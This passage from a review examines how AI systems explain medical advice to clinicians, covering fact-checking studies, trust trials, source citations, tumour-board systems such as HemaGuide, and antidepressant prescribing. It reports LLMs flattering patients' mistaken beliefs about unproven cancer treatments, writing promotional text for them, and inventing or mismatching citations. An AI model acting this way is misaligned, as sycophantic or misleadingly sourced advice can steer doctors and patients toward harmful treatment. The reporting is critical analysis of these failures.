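In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) object more generally to automatic true-or-false verdicts on medical claims. Many claims are too vague for a verdict, and the labels are partly subjective. For example, "The course lasts six months" could describe the standard course or a plan for one woman. They want the software to treat fact-checking as a conversation with the user, in which such ambiguities could come up before anyone chooses a label.

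### How many errors the checker found

Vladika and colleagues tested their system on questions that a physician on the team had written from the guidelines, and on real, anonymised cases from a tumour board. Assessors compared each answer before and after checking and judged how many of the false claims the checker had found.

| Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False claims found |
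|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 12% | 0% | 47% |
| Tumour board cases | 40% | 6% | 44% |

In the paper, 40% of tumour board answers improved and more than half stayed the same. The abstract describes this as a 40% improvement in overall answer quality, but the figure does not measure how much better the answers got.

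The last column matters most to a doctor reading the checked answer. On the tumour board cases, the checker was right 97% of the time when it labelled a claim false, so its warnings deserve attention. But it missed more than half of the false claims, and these reached the final answer labelled "true", which a doctor could reasonably take as a reason to check no further.

Hallucinations, claims the model had invented, were even harder to catch. The checker found 25% of them in the tumour board answers, but only about 1% of the 519 claims were hallucinations, so that percentage is based on roughly five claims.

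Other details make the tumour board result less certain than the rest. One medically trained scientist rated those answers, supervised by the physician who had written the system's prompts. Four blinded physicians rated the answers to the 60 new questions, where the gain was the smallest of the three. Vladika and colleagues think the tumour board cases improved more because they were more complex. That is plausible, but the change of assessor could also have contributed. The paper also gives two values for balanced accuracy on the tumour board cases, 78% in the text and 91% in a table. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false claims found and the share of true claims left alone. These shares were 44% and 100%, so the value should be 72%.

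Automatic grading gave mixed results. On the 50 prostate questions, another LLM scored the correctness of GPT-4o's answers at 66 out of 100 both before and after checking. On AMEGA, a set of 20 patient cases with 1,307 marking criteria, checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5. A simpler method, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, raised the score to 28.3. Smaller models gained more from atomic checking than from self-criticism. This could matter to hospitals that want to run a model on their own computers, although atomic checking requires processing about ten times as much text as the first answer alone.

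Even if self-criticism produces slightly better answers, it gives the doctor nothing to inspect, so she can't tell which parts of an answer are sound. Atomic fact-checking is the better explanation mainly because it links claims to guideline passages, but those links are sometimes wrong. When the team asked GPT-4o to pick the guideline passage that best matched a claim, its first choice was correct in 75% of cases, and the correct passage was among its first three choices in 92%. An interface that shows only the first choice would therefore show the wrong passage about a quarter of the time.

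### Trust among 356 clinicians

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. Atomic fact-checking raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%.

The researchers also report the effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. For atomic fact-checking, d was 0.94. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating with fact-checking would be higher than about 83% of the ratings without it. More traditional forms of transparency increased trust less, with d between 0.25 and 0.50.

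This is a large effect in a large trial. Six of its eleven researchers had also worked on the method, so an independent replication would be valuable, but random assignment makes it likely that the display changed the ratings.

The trial's abstract does not show whether the change was for the better. It does not mention whether any of the recommendations were wrong, and it gives no separate trust figures for right and wrong ones. Very different patterns could produce the same total. Suppose 80 of every 100 recommendations were right. Trust would reach about 66.5% if clinicians trusted 83% of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones, or if they trusted about two-thirds of both. In the first case, the display would be an excellent safeguard against bad advice. In the second, trust in bad advice would have risen from about 27% to 67%.

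Extra trust could also be beneficial. Clinicians initially trusted only 27% of the recommendations, so if most were sound, the clinicians were too sceptical and more trust would correct some of their under-reliance.

Showing a source beside each claim could improve clinicians' judgement, but it could also lead to misplaced trust. A clinician who can compare one claim with one passage may notice a mismatch that she would have missed in a page of prose. But seven claims in a row, each with a source, can look like proof of the whole recommendation. All seven can be true while the recommendation is wrong, because the checker can examine only the claims in the answer. If the woman in the example had severe heart failure and the answer failed to mention it, every claim about trastuzumab could still be labelled "true".

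*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians' trust in AI consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations, but that they often could not reliably distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A display that increases trust this much will therefore probably increase acceptance, and may do so for incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones.

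### Citations that look better than the advice

Displaying sources is of little use if the sources do not exist, and LLMs without a search tool tend to invent them. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) compares ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that retrieves guideline passages, puts references in the text and shows a preview of each source. Thirty urologists assessed both systems on ten urological cancer cases.

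| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Source correctly attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Source verifiable | 84% | 35% |

Twenty-eight percent of ChatGPT's citations did not exist or were out of date, and 83% did not specify a section. The missing sections may well be the more common obstacle in practice. A doctor can identify a made-up paper with a quick search, but a real guideline cited as a whole may run to hundreds of pages, and few people will read it to check one sentence. UroBot's citations matched the guidelines down to the subsection and page.

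The urologists consistently preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. UroBot gave better recommendations as well as better citations, so the comparison cannot show how much of their trust came from the citations.

It is more worrying that UroBot's citations were more reliable than its advice. Its references led to the right pages, but the urologists judged about a quarter of its recommendations incorrect, so a wrong recommendation came with a real guideline, an exact page and a preview of the text. ChatGPT was wrong more often, but its vague references gave a careful reader some reason to be suspicious.

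A model can give bad advice even when it quotes a real source correctly. The passage may be about a different stage of the disease, as with the taxane study that Watson attached for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. It may describe one acceptable option when another is clearly better for this patient. It may also set a condition that the model did not account for, such as adequate kidney function.

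### Questions that already favour a treatment

The wording of a question can also distort an LLM's answer. Developers train LLMs to be helpful and agreeable, and the models often agree with what a user appears to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 1,272 conversations with 14 LLMs in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*.

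The researchers chose 15 standard cancer treatments, such as mastectomy and chemotherapy, and 15 unproven ones, such as colloidal silver and alkaline water. For each treatment they wrote five messages from an imaginary patient. In the favourable version, the patient asks about the treatment being effective, mentions a friend who improved on it, asks the model to confirm that it is safe, thanks the model for recommending it, and finally asks for promotional text for a blog. The unfavourable version reverses the key words, so the friend gets worse and the patient plans to avoid the treatment.

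When the messages expressed a patient's mistaken belief, such as a preference for colloidal silver or doubts about chemotherapy, 14.4% of the conversations were judged unsafe, compared with 5.1% when the messages agreed with the evidence. Another LLM rated the conversations and counted one as unsafe if its answers scored poorly on a safety scale or contained a critical failure, such as endorsing something harmful.

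For doctors, these figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, 105 involved promotional text, which a doctor has little reason to request. On a three-point scale for the accuracy of the evidence, the average fell only from 2.80 to 2.68. Three models gave unsafe answers in 0.8% of conversations, while the worst did so in 36.8%. Newer models have since replaced several of the 14. The scoring is also a weakness, because the LLM's overall verdict matched the human one in only 73% of the conversations used to test it.

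The models also had no papers or guidelines to search, so the experiment cannot show that a literature assistant will find support for whatever treatment a doctor has in mind. Yun and colleagues (2026), whom Kouzy and colleagues cite, come closer to showing this. They found that LLMs could draw contradictory conclusions from identical evidence depending on whether a clinical question was framed favourably or unfavourably, especially over several turns of conversation. Retrieval would not prevent this, because the LLM can summarise the same passages differently each time.

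Slanted summaries of the evidence are likely to be a bigger problem for unusual treatments. A common drug usually has several large trials and a guideline recommendation, so a slanted summary is easy to expose. A rare use of a drug may have only one small trial and a few reports of single patients. Doctors are more inclined to publish a surprising recovery than another failure, so even an unbiased search can return mostly favourable cases. A doctor who then asks "What supports this drug for my patient?" will get genuine references but a misleading balance of evidence.

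She can easily test for this by also asking for the best evidence against the treatment. If both answers cite the same studies but draw opposite conclusions, the summaries are useless as evidence and she needs to read the studies. Yang's prototype has an advantage because its designers meant it to show a lack of support without the doctor having to ask.

### Three checks on a source

Before relying on a cited source, a doctor has to check that it exists, that it contains the claim, and that it applies to her patient. Software can now help a great deal with the first check, because a system that copies passages from a stored library can't easily cite a nonexistent paper. Someone still has to keep the library current, and the doctor should check the date, since a withdrawn guideline can still open normally.

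The clinician has to read the passage and some of the text around it to find out whether the source contains the claim. The Munich system cuts guidelines into pieces of a few hundred words, so a recommendation can end up in one piece and its exceptions in the next, and the LLM may have received only the piece with the recommendation.

The hardest question to judge is whether the evidence applies to the patient. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), which describes an earlier prototype from Yang's group, mentions PICO (population, intervention, comparison and outcome), a framework that clinicians learn for turning a medical question into search terms. It works equally well for criticising a paper. For the woman considering trastuzumab, the doctor would ask whether the trial included people with heart disease, and whether participants received the same dose and chemotherapy as she would. The doctor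 would look at what the other group in the trial received, because a drug that beats no treatment may still be worse than the best alternative, and would check whether the trial measured survival or only tumour size.

Software can compare a trial's entry criteria with a patient's record, but the doctor or the tumour board has to supply whatever the record leaves out, such as frailty or the patient's wishes.

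Hardly anyone will do all this for every claim. The median answer in the Munich study contained seven atomic facts, which would mean 21 checks. It makes more sense to start with the claim that would change the treatment if it were false. In the trastuzumab example, that is probably the length of the course, since the other two claims are routine.

When an AI recommends an unusual treatment, the doctor should start with the claim that justifies departing from the guideline. A guideline passage is little help because it will normally support the usual treatment, so the doctor has to read the trial or case report behind the exception. Some systems predict the opposite of a trial's average result for a particular patient. In that case, even a careful reading of the trial cannot show whether to believe the prediction or the trial result.

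## Genetic markers as the explanation in tumour boards

Cancer specialists often justify departing from the guideline by citing a mutation in the tumour. Molecular tumour boards do this routinely because many of their patients have few standard options left. The board at the University Hospital Regensburg in Germany, for example, took patients who had exhausted or nearly exhausted the guideline treatments, or who had a rare tumour with no standard treatment (Scheiter, Mellin and colleagues, 2026, *Supplementary biomarker testing in molecular tumor boards increases actionable therapy recommendations*).

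When an AI system recommends a drug to a tumour board, the reason it gives is usually just that the patient has a particular mutation. Doctors can easily check the mutation in the laboratory report. But a doctor who accepts the reason also accepts that the mutation drives the cancer, that patients with the mutation respond to the drug, and that this patient can take the drug.

### From a mutation to a drug

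A laboratory first reads selected genes in a tumour sample to find mutations that the tumour has acquired, unlike the inherited variants that affect how a patient's body breaks down a drug. The result may not hold for the rest of the cancer. Scheiter and colleagues cite a study of 137 pairs of original tumours and metastases. Nectin-4, a protein that one cancer drug targets, was missing or much scarcer in 39% of the metastases.

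Some AI systems predict genetic markers instead of measuring them. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of systems that carry out several steps by themselves, describes a GPT-4-based system that uses microscope images to detect mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF. If the system gives such a mutation as the reason for a treatment, that reason is a prediction from the images.

Someone then has to judge whether the mutation matters. Tumours accumulate many harmless changes, called passengers, alongside the few that drive their growth. Three expert groups have published a common points system for sorting them. A variant (a particular change in a gene) gains points if, for example, tumours often have a change at the same position, and loses points if it is common in the general population. A variant with 10 or more points is classed as oncogenic, or cancer-causing, one with 6 to 9 as likely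 oncogenic, one with 0 to 5 as of uncertain significance, and one with a negative total as benign or likely benign. A rare variant can stay in the uncertain group for years simply because nobody has studied it.

A mutation can drive a cancer and still be a poor target for treatment, so experts separately grade the evidence that patients with the marker respond to a drug. One common reference is OncoKB, a database from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues (2025) summarise its levels in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*. At level 1, the US drug regulator recognises the marker as predicting response to an approved drug in a specific disease. At level 2, professional guidelines recommend the marker. Level 3 requires compelling clinical evidence, and lower levels cover biological evidence and early data. ESCAT, a European scale, serves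 the same purpose.

The Regensburg board's scheme shows more clearly where the evidence comes from. Tier m1 is evidence from patients with the same type of tumour, and m2 is evidence from patients with a different type. A letter after the tier shows whether the evidence came from prospective studies (A), retrospective studies (B) or case reports (C). Tier m3 is laboratory evidence, and m4 is a biological argument without clinical data.

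All these grades apply to a combination of variant, cancer and drug. A grade attached to the gene alone loses most of its meaning.

Finally, the board has to find a drug this patient can get or a trial they can join. Software can help with the search, but Daghir-Wojtkowiak, Alfaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging knowledge for explainable AI in personalized cancer treatment* that descriptions of cancers in medical databases often follow no standard naming convention, which makes reliable matching harder. The patient may also be too ill for the drug, or the insurer may refuse to pay.

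Of the 658 patients in Regensburg, 329 received a treatment recommendation, and doctors carried out 100 of the recommendations. The team could assess the response in 64 patients, of whom 29 (45%) benefited. The 29 include patients whose tumours only stopped growing, and some of those tumours might have stopped for a while without the treatment. Human experts with each patient's full record made these recommendations, so even a sound marker-based explanation leaves a good chance that the drug will fail.

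### BRAF V600E in melanoma and colorectal cancer

The BRAF gene codes for a protein that passes on growth signals inside the cell. The V600E variant changes one building block of that protein and leaves it permanently switched on. Roughly half of melanomas have a BRAF mutation, usually this one, and about one in ten colorectal cancers has it.

Vemurafenib blocks the altered protein produced by the BRAF V600E mutation. Chapman and colleagues (2011) compared it with chemotherapy in 675 patients with melanoma and this mutation. Tumours shrank substantially in 48% of patients on vemurafenib and 5% of those on chemotherapy. Kopetz and colleagues (2015) tested the drug in 21 patients with colorectal cancer and the same mutation, and only one responded.

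Laboratory research from 2012 found that when vemurafenib blocks BRAF in colorectal cancer cells, another protein, EGFR, becomes more active and restores the growth signal by a different route. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR, which may explain why vemurafenib works better against melanoma. For colorectal cancer, doctors therefore combine a BRAF inhibitor with cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR. The BEACON trial (2019) tested cetuximab with encorafenib, a newer BRAF inhibitor, in patients who had already had other treatment. BREAKWATER (2025) tested the two drugs with chemotherapy as the first treatment for metastatic disease.

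| Cancer with BRAF V600E | Treatment | Patients who responded | Response in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Vemurafenib | 48% | 5% (chemotherapy) |
| Colorectal, mostly treated before | Vemurafenib | 5% | No comparison group |
| Colorectal, treated before | Encorafenib and cetuximab | 20% | 2% (chemotherapy and cetuximab) |
| Colorectal, first treatment | Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy | 61% | 40% (standard treatment) |

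Encorafenib with cetuximab is now the usual choice for these colorectal cancers, with chemotherapy if the patient has had no earlier treatment for metastases.

Suppose a system recommends vemurafenib alone for a man with colorectal cancer, citing his BRAF V600E mutation and the melanoma trial. The laboratory report confirms the mutation, the mutation drives his cancer, the drug blocks the altered protein, and the trial is real and large. A clinician could verify all of this, yet the drug would probably fail. In the Regensburg scheme, the melanoma trial would count as m2A, and a busy reader could easily mistake the A for a top grade.

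The marker can also mislead a sceptical doctor. A doctor who remembers that BRAF inhibitors failed in colorectal cancer may reject encorafenib with cetuximab, which would be under-reliance. A marker-based explanation is safe to act on only if it includes the cancer the evidence comes from and every drug in the combination.

### How HemaGuide arrives at its reasons

HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers, covers most of the path from a laboratory result to a proposed drug. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026) built it in Heidelberg and describe it in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*. Doctors load the document they wrote for the tumour board, and an LLM sorts its contents into fields such as the diagnosis and earlier treatments. The software then works in one of three modes.

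| Mode | Typical case | What the LLM receives | What the doctor sees as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A new diagnosis with a standard risk | A treatment flowchart for the disease | The path through the flowchart |
| Advanced | A relapse or an unusual history | Similar past cases, papers, conference abstracts and the flowchart | A rationale drawing on precedents and studies |
| Molecular | Any case with genetic results | Database entries on each variant, papers, and past cases with the same gene | The points for each variant, criterion by criterion, and the cited papers |

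Cases with genetic results go to the molecular mode automatically. For the rest, the LLM chooses the mode.

The advanced mode also shows what a board decided for similar patients, a kind of explanation that Watson lacked. HemaGuide's memory holds more than 2,000 cases that the Heidelberg boards discussed in 2024 and 2025. These precedents can cover people whom trials leave out, such as a frail patient whose cancer has returned after five treatments. But a precedent mainly records what colleagues chose, so HemaGuide can present a habit of the Heidelberg boards as a reason for a treatment. Zoller and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards their own centre's preferred treatments and trials.

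If the search finds no similar case and no relevant paper, HemaGuide answers from the LLM alone and warns the doctor that it found no supporting evidence. For unconventional advice, that warning may be more useful than any citation. The team has not yet systematically tested how the system behaves in such cases or calibrated the cut-off for calling two patients similar.

Unlike Watson, HemaGuide gives the flowcharts, precedents and papers to the LLM before it writes the recommendation, so they can at least influence it. To measure that influence, the team switched off parts of the system and ran 15 cases through 11 configurations. Without any sources, the LLM matched the board in none of the 15 cases, and the full system matched it in 13. With the flowchart alone, the system matched the board in all five standard cases but in only one of the five complex ones. With precedents, papers and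 a fuller statement of the clinical question, it matched the board in four of those five.

Few developers offer this much evidence that their sources affect the advice, although five cases of each type is a very small sample. The result also applies to the sources only as a group. The LLM writes the reason that the doctor reads, and for a particular patient it may cite a paper that did not affect the advice.

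### A trial of a different BRAF mutation

Zoller and colleagues illustrate the molecular mode with a patient who had plasma cell leukaemia, an aggressive relative of multiple myeloma. The disease had progressed after several treatments, and the tumour had a BRAF variant called N581I. HemaGuide classified the variant as likely oncogenic, with a score of 9 points, then searched for papers and found a phase 2 trial that combined a BRAF inhibitor with a MEK inhibitor, which blocks the next protein in the signalling chain. The resulting recommendation matched the board's.

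According to its title in the paper's reference list, the trial studied multiple myeloma with BRAF V600E. N581I is a different change in the same gene. Laboratory studies group it with variants that are weakly active on their own and depend on signals from elsewhere in the cell. Drugs designed for V600E tend to work poorly against these variants. The trial therefore supports the treatment much less than a doctor would assume from a citation about "BRAF". Zoller and colleagues describe a standard literature query that includes the gene's name, but they do not mention including the exact variant. This may be why the query returned the V600E trial.

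The board may still have had good reasons for its choice. This patient had few options, and a MEK inhibitor might help even where a BRAF inhibitor does not. But because the board's choice matched the software's recommendation, a concordance study would simply count the case as a success.

The team also tested variant grading separately, on 70 variants with reference grades. HemaGuide correctly classified 56 of them (80%) as benign, uncertain or oncogenic. It never labelled an oncogenic variant benign, which the paper presents as an important safeguard. However, its sensitivity was 88%, so it missed about one in eight oncogenic variants, evidently by calling them uncertain. The software runs its targeted search for papers only on variants it has graded oncogenic or likely oncogenic, so an "uncertain" grade may have the same effect for the patient as a "benign" one, because no matching drug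 appears.

Errors in the other direction were slightly more common. About one in six variants that HemaGuide called oncogenic were not, according to the reference grades. The test covered only variants that swap one building block of a protein for another, and left out gene fusions and extra copies of genes, which can also determine the choice of drug.

### Agreement with the boards in Munich and Heidelberg

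Most of the other evidence for HemaGuide is its concordance with tumour board decisions, which has the usual limits as evidence. At Munich University Hospital, its advice matched the board's decision in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%), across 47 diseases. In Heidelberg, the team ran HemaGuide the day before each board meeting for a month. The board decided without seeing the advice, which matched its decision in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%). The similar rates suggest that the system does not depend on one hospital's documentation, though both are German university hospitals with access to much the same drugs.

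The scoring was fairly generous. Reviewers gave up to 4 points for the drugs, 2 for the aim of the treatment and 4 for the dose and the patient's risks, and counted 8 out of 10 as agreement, so a recommendation could lose half the points for the drugs and still pass. The team also excluded 22 Munich cases in which the patient entered a clinical trial, as patients with rare markers often do.

These rates are weak evidence about marker-based explanations. Doctors choose most approved treatments for blood cancer on clinical grounds, and only 107 of the cases in HemaGuide's memory involved personalised molecular diagnostics. Zoller and colleagues break the agreement rates down by type of cancer rather than by mode, so agreement in the molecular mode could be much higher or lower than 82%.

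In 57% of the 101 disagreements in Munich and 4 of the 11 in Heidelberg, the difference was over a regimen that still fitted the guidelines. The rest fell into categories such as overtreatment, undertreatment and missed contraindications. By this count, potentially more serious disagreements arose for about 8% of the Munich patients and 11% of the Heidelberg patients. Invented drugs or facts appeared in only 2 of 664 cases across all the tests.

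Four resident physicians also worked through 30 complex cases, alone or with HemaGuide. Alone, they matched the board in about 60% of cases. With HemaGuide, they came close to senior physicians and did better in some comparisons. That could be valuable in a hospital where one or two doctors treat every kind of blood cancer. But physicians had judged HemaGuide's own recommendations correct in 77 to 85% of other complex cases, depending on the disease group, so residents who simply copied it would also have improved.

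Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when their doctors use the system. The team is preparing a clinical trial to find out, according to the German Cancer Research Center's *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*. Similar systems also lack this evidence because researchers have tested them mainly on simulated patients or old records, according to *Agentic AI in medicine*.

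### When the citation and the marker do not match

Simpler tools make the weak points of marker-based explanations easier to see. In Tübingen, Berman and colleagues connected Llama 2, a small LLM from 2023, to the medical database PubMed and asked it for the best treatment for a given cancer and mutation. In 40 answers, 17% of the references did not exist. Some of the real references were no more useful, such as a 1999 paper on the crystal structure of the protein RhoA, which one answer cited as an insight into resistance to drugs against HER2.

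In 82.5% of the answers, at least one cited article mentioned the patient's type of cancer, but only half of the answers cited any article that mentioned the mutation. This is the reverse of the vemurafenib mistake, because the evidence usually concerned the right cancer but often didn't mention the marker meant to justify the drug. The software also chose which mutations to ask about by checking whether OncoKB listed the gene at level 1, 2 or 3. For example, it treated NRAS as a level 1 gene, although that level refers to a specific disease.

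Clinicians judged 32% of the Tübingen suggestions equal to the board's and another 16% plausible alternatives. When a clinician wrote the questions for the same cases, the shares were 25% and 37.5%. The clinician's questions produced more defensible treatments overall but fewer matches with the board, so counting only matches would have made the advice look worse.

Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025) in Augsburg gave ChatGPT 4.0 the details of 20 patients whom a molecular tumour board had discussed in 2021. Their paper, *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0 to generate molecular tumor board recommendations*, reports a median of three treatment suggestions per patient from ChatGPT and one from the board. ChatGPT also relied more often on weak or preclinical evidence. By the team's threshold on the ESCAT scale, half of the patients had no targetable mutation and none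 had more than two, so an LLM that suggests three treatments for such patients has to include some with weaker support.

In one answer that the team published in full, ChatGPT suggested drugs against EGFR, such as cetuximab, for a patient with rectal cancer and nine variants. It based this on an EGFR variant in the tumour, with the caveat that the variant was little studied. But its source was a paper about an EGFR mutation that makes colorectal cancer resistant to cetuximab. It also suggested drugs against ALK and JAK1 because of variants in those genes.

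The same list contained a well-known variant in POLE, a gene that helps cells correct copying errors. Tumours with this variant collect very many mutations, so most of the others on the list were probably passengers. Heavily mutated tumours also respond to immunotherapy more often than most. ChatGPT proposed testing how many mutations the tumour had and mentioned immunotherapy, but it didn't link either to POLE. Schmutz and colleagues chose this case as their example because ChatGPT's three answers to it were the most consistent. A doctor who repeated the question to check the advice would have been falsely reassured.

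ChatGPT took a median of 15 minutes per case and the oncologists took 35. The board would lose some of that time saving if it had to check two extra suggestions for every patient.

Dougherty's *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant* describes a narrower tool that avoids some of these problems. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston linked GPT-4o to a database in which experts record the drugs approved for particular cancers and markers. The tool answered about 100 realistic questions from oncologists with 93% accuracy. At first, it sometimes invented an approved drug when none existed. After the team changed a setting to make the LLM less creative, it reported instead that it had found no approved option.

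A database that links each drug to a cancer as well as a marker should prevent the vemurafenib mistake. But it is of little use for patients with no approved options left, and many who reach a molecular tumour board are in that position.

### What oncologists do with the advice

In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, Li, Hall and colleagues (2026) studied 16 oncologists who prepared tumour board cases with Microsoft's general assistant Copilot and with a specialised system that divides the work among several AI agents. The oncologists were more willing to adopt the specialised system. They were often overconfident in the AI's patient summaries and sceptical of its treatment recommendations. Links to sources and records of the agents' steps did not bring their trust into line with what the systems could do. The sample was small, but the finding is discouraging for anyone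 who expects visible sources to correct misplaced trust.

Trusting a summary too much is particularly risky when the treatment depends on a marker. If the summary shortens "BRAF N581I" to "BRAF mutation", the whole board may reason correctly from the wrong information. Even members who doubt the drug may not check the laboratory report.

The thoracic tumour board at Stanford already displays AI-written summaries during its meetings, according to *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*. Matthew Matasar, a blood cancer specialist at Rutgers Cancer Institute, says in CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Already Being Used in Blood Cancer Tumor Boards?* that his team also uses tools that retrieve medical literature during live discussions.

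The head and neck board in Mainz saw the LLMs' advice only after deciding. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* that the ethics committee allowed a change only if an LLM's advice included a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged. This rule partly explains why there was only one substantial change in 17 cases, because a treatment that was merely as good as the board's could not replace it. That change concerned the missing follow-up examination identified by Gemma 3, one of the two LLMs, and did not involve a drug or a marker.

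Board members also judged whether each LLM's advice could harm the patient. Gemma 3 had caught the forgotten examination, but they saw potential harm in 27% of their ratings of it, compared with 17% for the other model. Some problems came from misreading the record. In one case an LLM mistook a biopsy for an incomplete removal of the tumour, and some recommendations ignored earlier radiotherapy mentioned in the documents. The specialists were well placed to notice these errors because they had just discussed the patient and agreed on a plan. A doctor who works alone and starts by reading an AI recommendation that cites a real mutation has much less to compare it with.

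## Choosing an antidepressant with model advice or a genetic test

A doctor who prescribes an antidepressant usually decides alone with the patient, without a tumour board to debate an unusual suggestion, and the guidelines leave much of the choice open. According to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*, American guidelines suggest four classes of drug as first treatments, average response rates are similar across classes, and a drug may need 4 to 12 weeks to take effect. *Genotype influences antidepressant discontinuation in a pre-emptive pharmacogenetic testing population* estimates that only about 30% of patients recover fully on the first drug. A patient whose first two drugs fail can easily go half a year without effective treatment.

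This slow trial and error makes personalised advice attractive, but the drugs' similar average results don't show how much it could help. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients improve on drug A and 50 on drug B. If the same 50 people improve on both, the choice doesn't matter. If A helps one half and B the other, perfect advice could help all 100. The real overlap is probably somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows how large it is.

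### Right and wrong advice for 220 clinicians

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested how prescribers respond to a model's advice. The study recruited 220 American clinicians online, 195 of them in psychiatry, and asked each to choose an antidepressant in 17 written cases. The cases reused five invented patients with new names and ages. Each patient had not improved on an SSRI (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor), the most familiar class of antidepressant, and had a medical condition that made some drugs unsuitable.

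Five cases came without advice. In the other 12, the screen showed a list of five drugs, with rankings that the researchers had made up but presented as a model's. The top choice was right in eight cases and wrong in four. One wrong top choice was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

Five experienced psychopharmacologists rated 24 drugs for each patient. A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug that these experts most often rated best, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

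The advice came with one of three kinds of reason, or none:

| Reason shown with the advice | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A sentence saying that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature explanation: four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

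Without any advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. With advice, they averaged 0.356. Had they simply accepted every top choice, they would have scored 0.667.

Most of that gap came from under-reliance. When the advice was right, the average score was 0.384, so clinicians picked a drug rated best in at most 38% of those cases, even though one was at the top of the list. None of the explanations improved this score significantly.

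Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299. The feature explanation was the only type of explanation associated with a significant drop from the score without advice, from 0.357 to 0.262. That drop is about what would happen if a quarter of the clinicians switched from their usual choice to a drug rated poor. The other four drugs on the list were still reasonable, so the clinicians could see better options.

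Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the feature explanation was persuasive because it was short and easy to read. They cite earlier research in which people judged explanations with fewer causes to be more probable. Suppose a model recommends venlafaxine, and the explanation lists a failed SSRI, poor sleep, long-standing symptoms and high blood pressure. The doctor recognises every item from the record, so she may feel that she has checked the advice. But the list doesn't show whether high blood pressure counted for or against the drug. A prescribing rule that warns against venlafaxine for patients with high blood pressure would give her something to check the recommendation against.

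Clinicians given wrong advice scored best when they also saw prescribing rules, which fits this account but does not establish it. They scored 0.262 with a feature explanation and 0.298 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that wrong advice combined with a feature explanation led to worse choices, but not how much the explanation contributed.

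Clinicians' ratings would not have revealed the problem. Their confidence was 3.67 out of 5 both after wrong advice with a feature explanation and without any advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% of the time among those with no familiarity. Greater familiarity was also associated with lower scores, but with higher ratings of the recommendation's usefulness.

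The answer key is also limited because all five experts came from the northeastern United States. The scores measure agreement with this respected panel, so a score of 0.357 among people who mostly work in psychiatry suggests either poor choices or a good deal of reasonable disagreement.

### How an inherited variant changes a drug's level

A genetic test gives the prescriber a biological reason for choosing an antidepressant. These tests detect inherited variants, and the best-studied ones affect how quickly the body removes a drug. The genes CYP2D6 and CYP2C19 code for liver enzymes that break down many antidepressants. Laboratories use variants in these genes to classify people as poor, intermediate, normal, and rapid or ultrarapid metabolisers.

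The effect on the drug follows from a simple relation. Once someone has taken a steady dose for long enough,

average level in the blood = amount absorbed per day / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each day. If it halves, the level doubles.

A hypothetical patient is a CYP2C19 poor metaboliser and takes 40 mg of the SSRI citalopram a day, the usual maximum. If she clears the drug half as fast as most people, her blood contains as much as theirs would on 80 mg. High levels of citalopram can lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. *Pharmacogenetic Guidelines for Psychotropic Drugs* therefore lists 20 mg as the maximum for poor metabolisers in its table of gene-drug pairs. On 20 mg, her blood level would match most people's on 40 mg.

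In an ultrarapid metaboliser, the drug level may instead stay too low to help. *Precision medicine decision-making under pharmacogenomics in nursing* describes a large cohort in which both poor and ultrarapid metabolisers were more likely to switch early from escitalopram, which is closely related to citalopram.

A genetic test can still predict the wrong drug level, because other medicines affect the same enzymes. Omeprazole, a common stomach drug, inhibits CYP2C19, so a patient with normal CYP2C19 genes who takes it may clear citalopram slowly. Pharmacologists call this phenoconversion. *Beyond Genotype* argues that doctors should read a genetic result alongside the patient's current drugs and condition.

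Even a correct prediction covers only the amount of drug in her blood, not which drug will relieve her depression. If citalopram would not help her at any dose, adjusting the dose makes it safer but does not treat her depression.

### From a gene to a coloured warning

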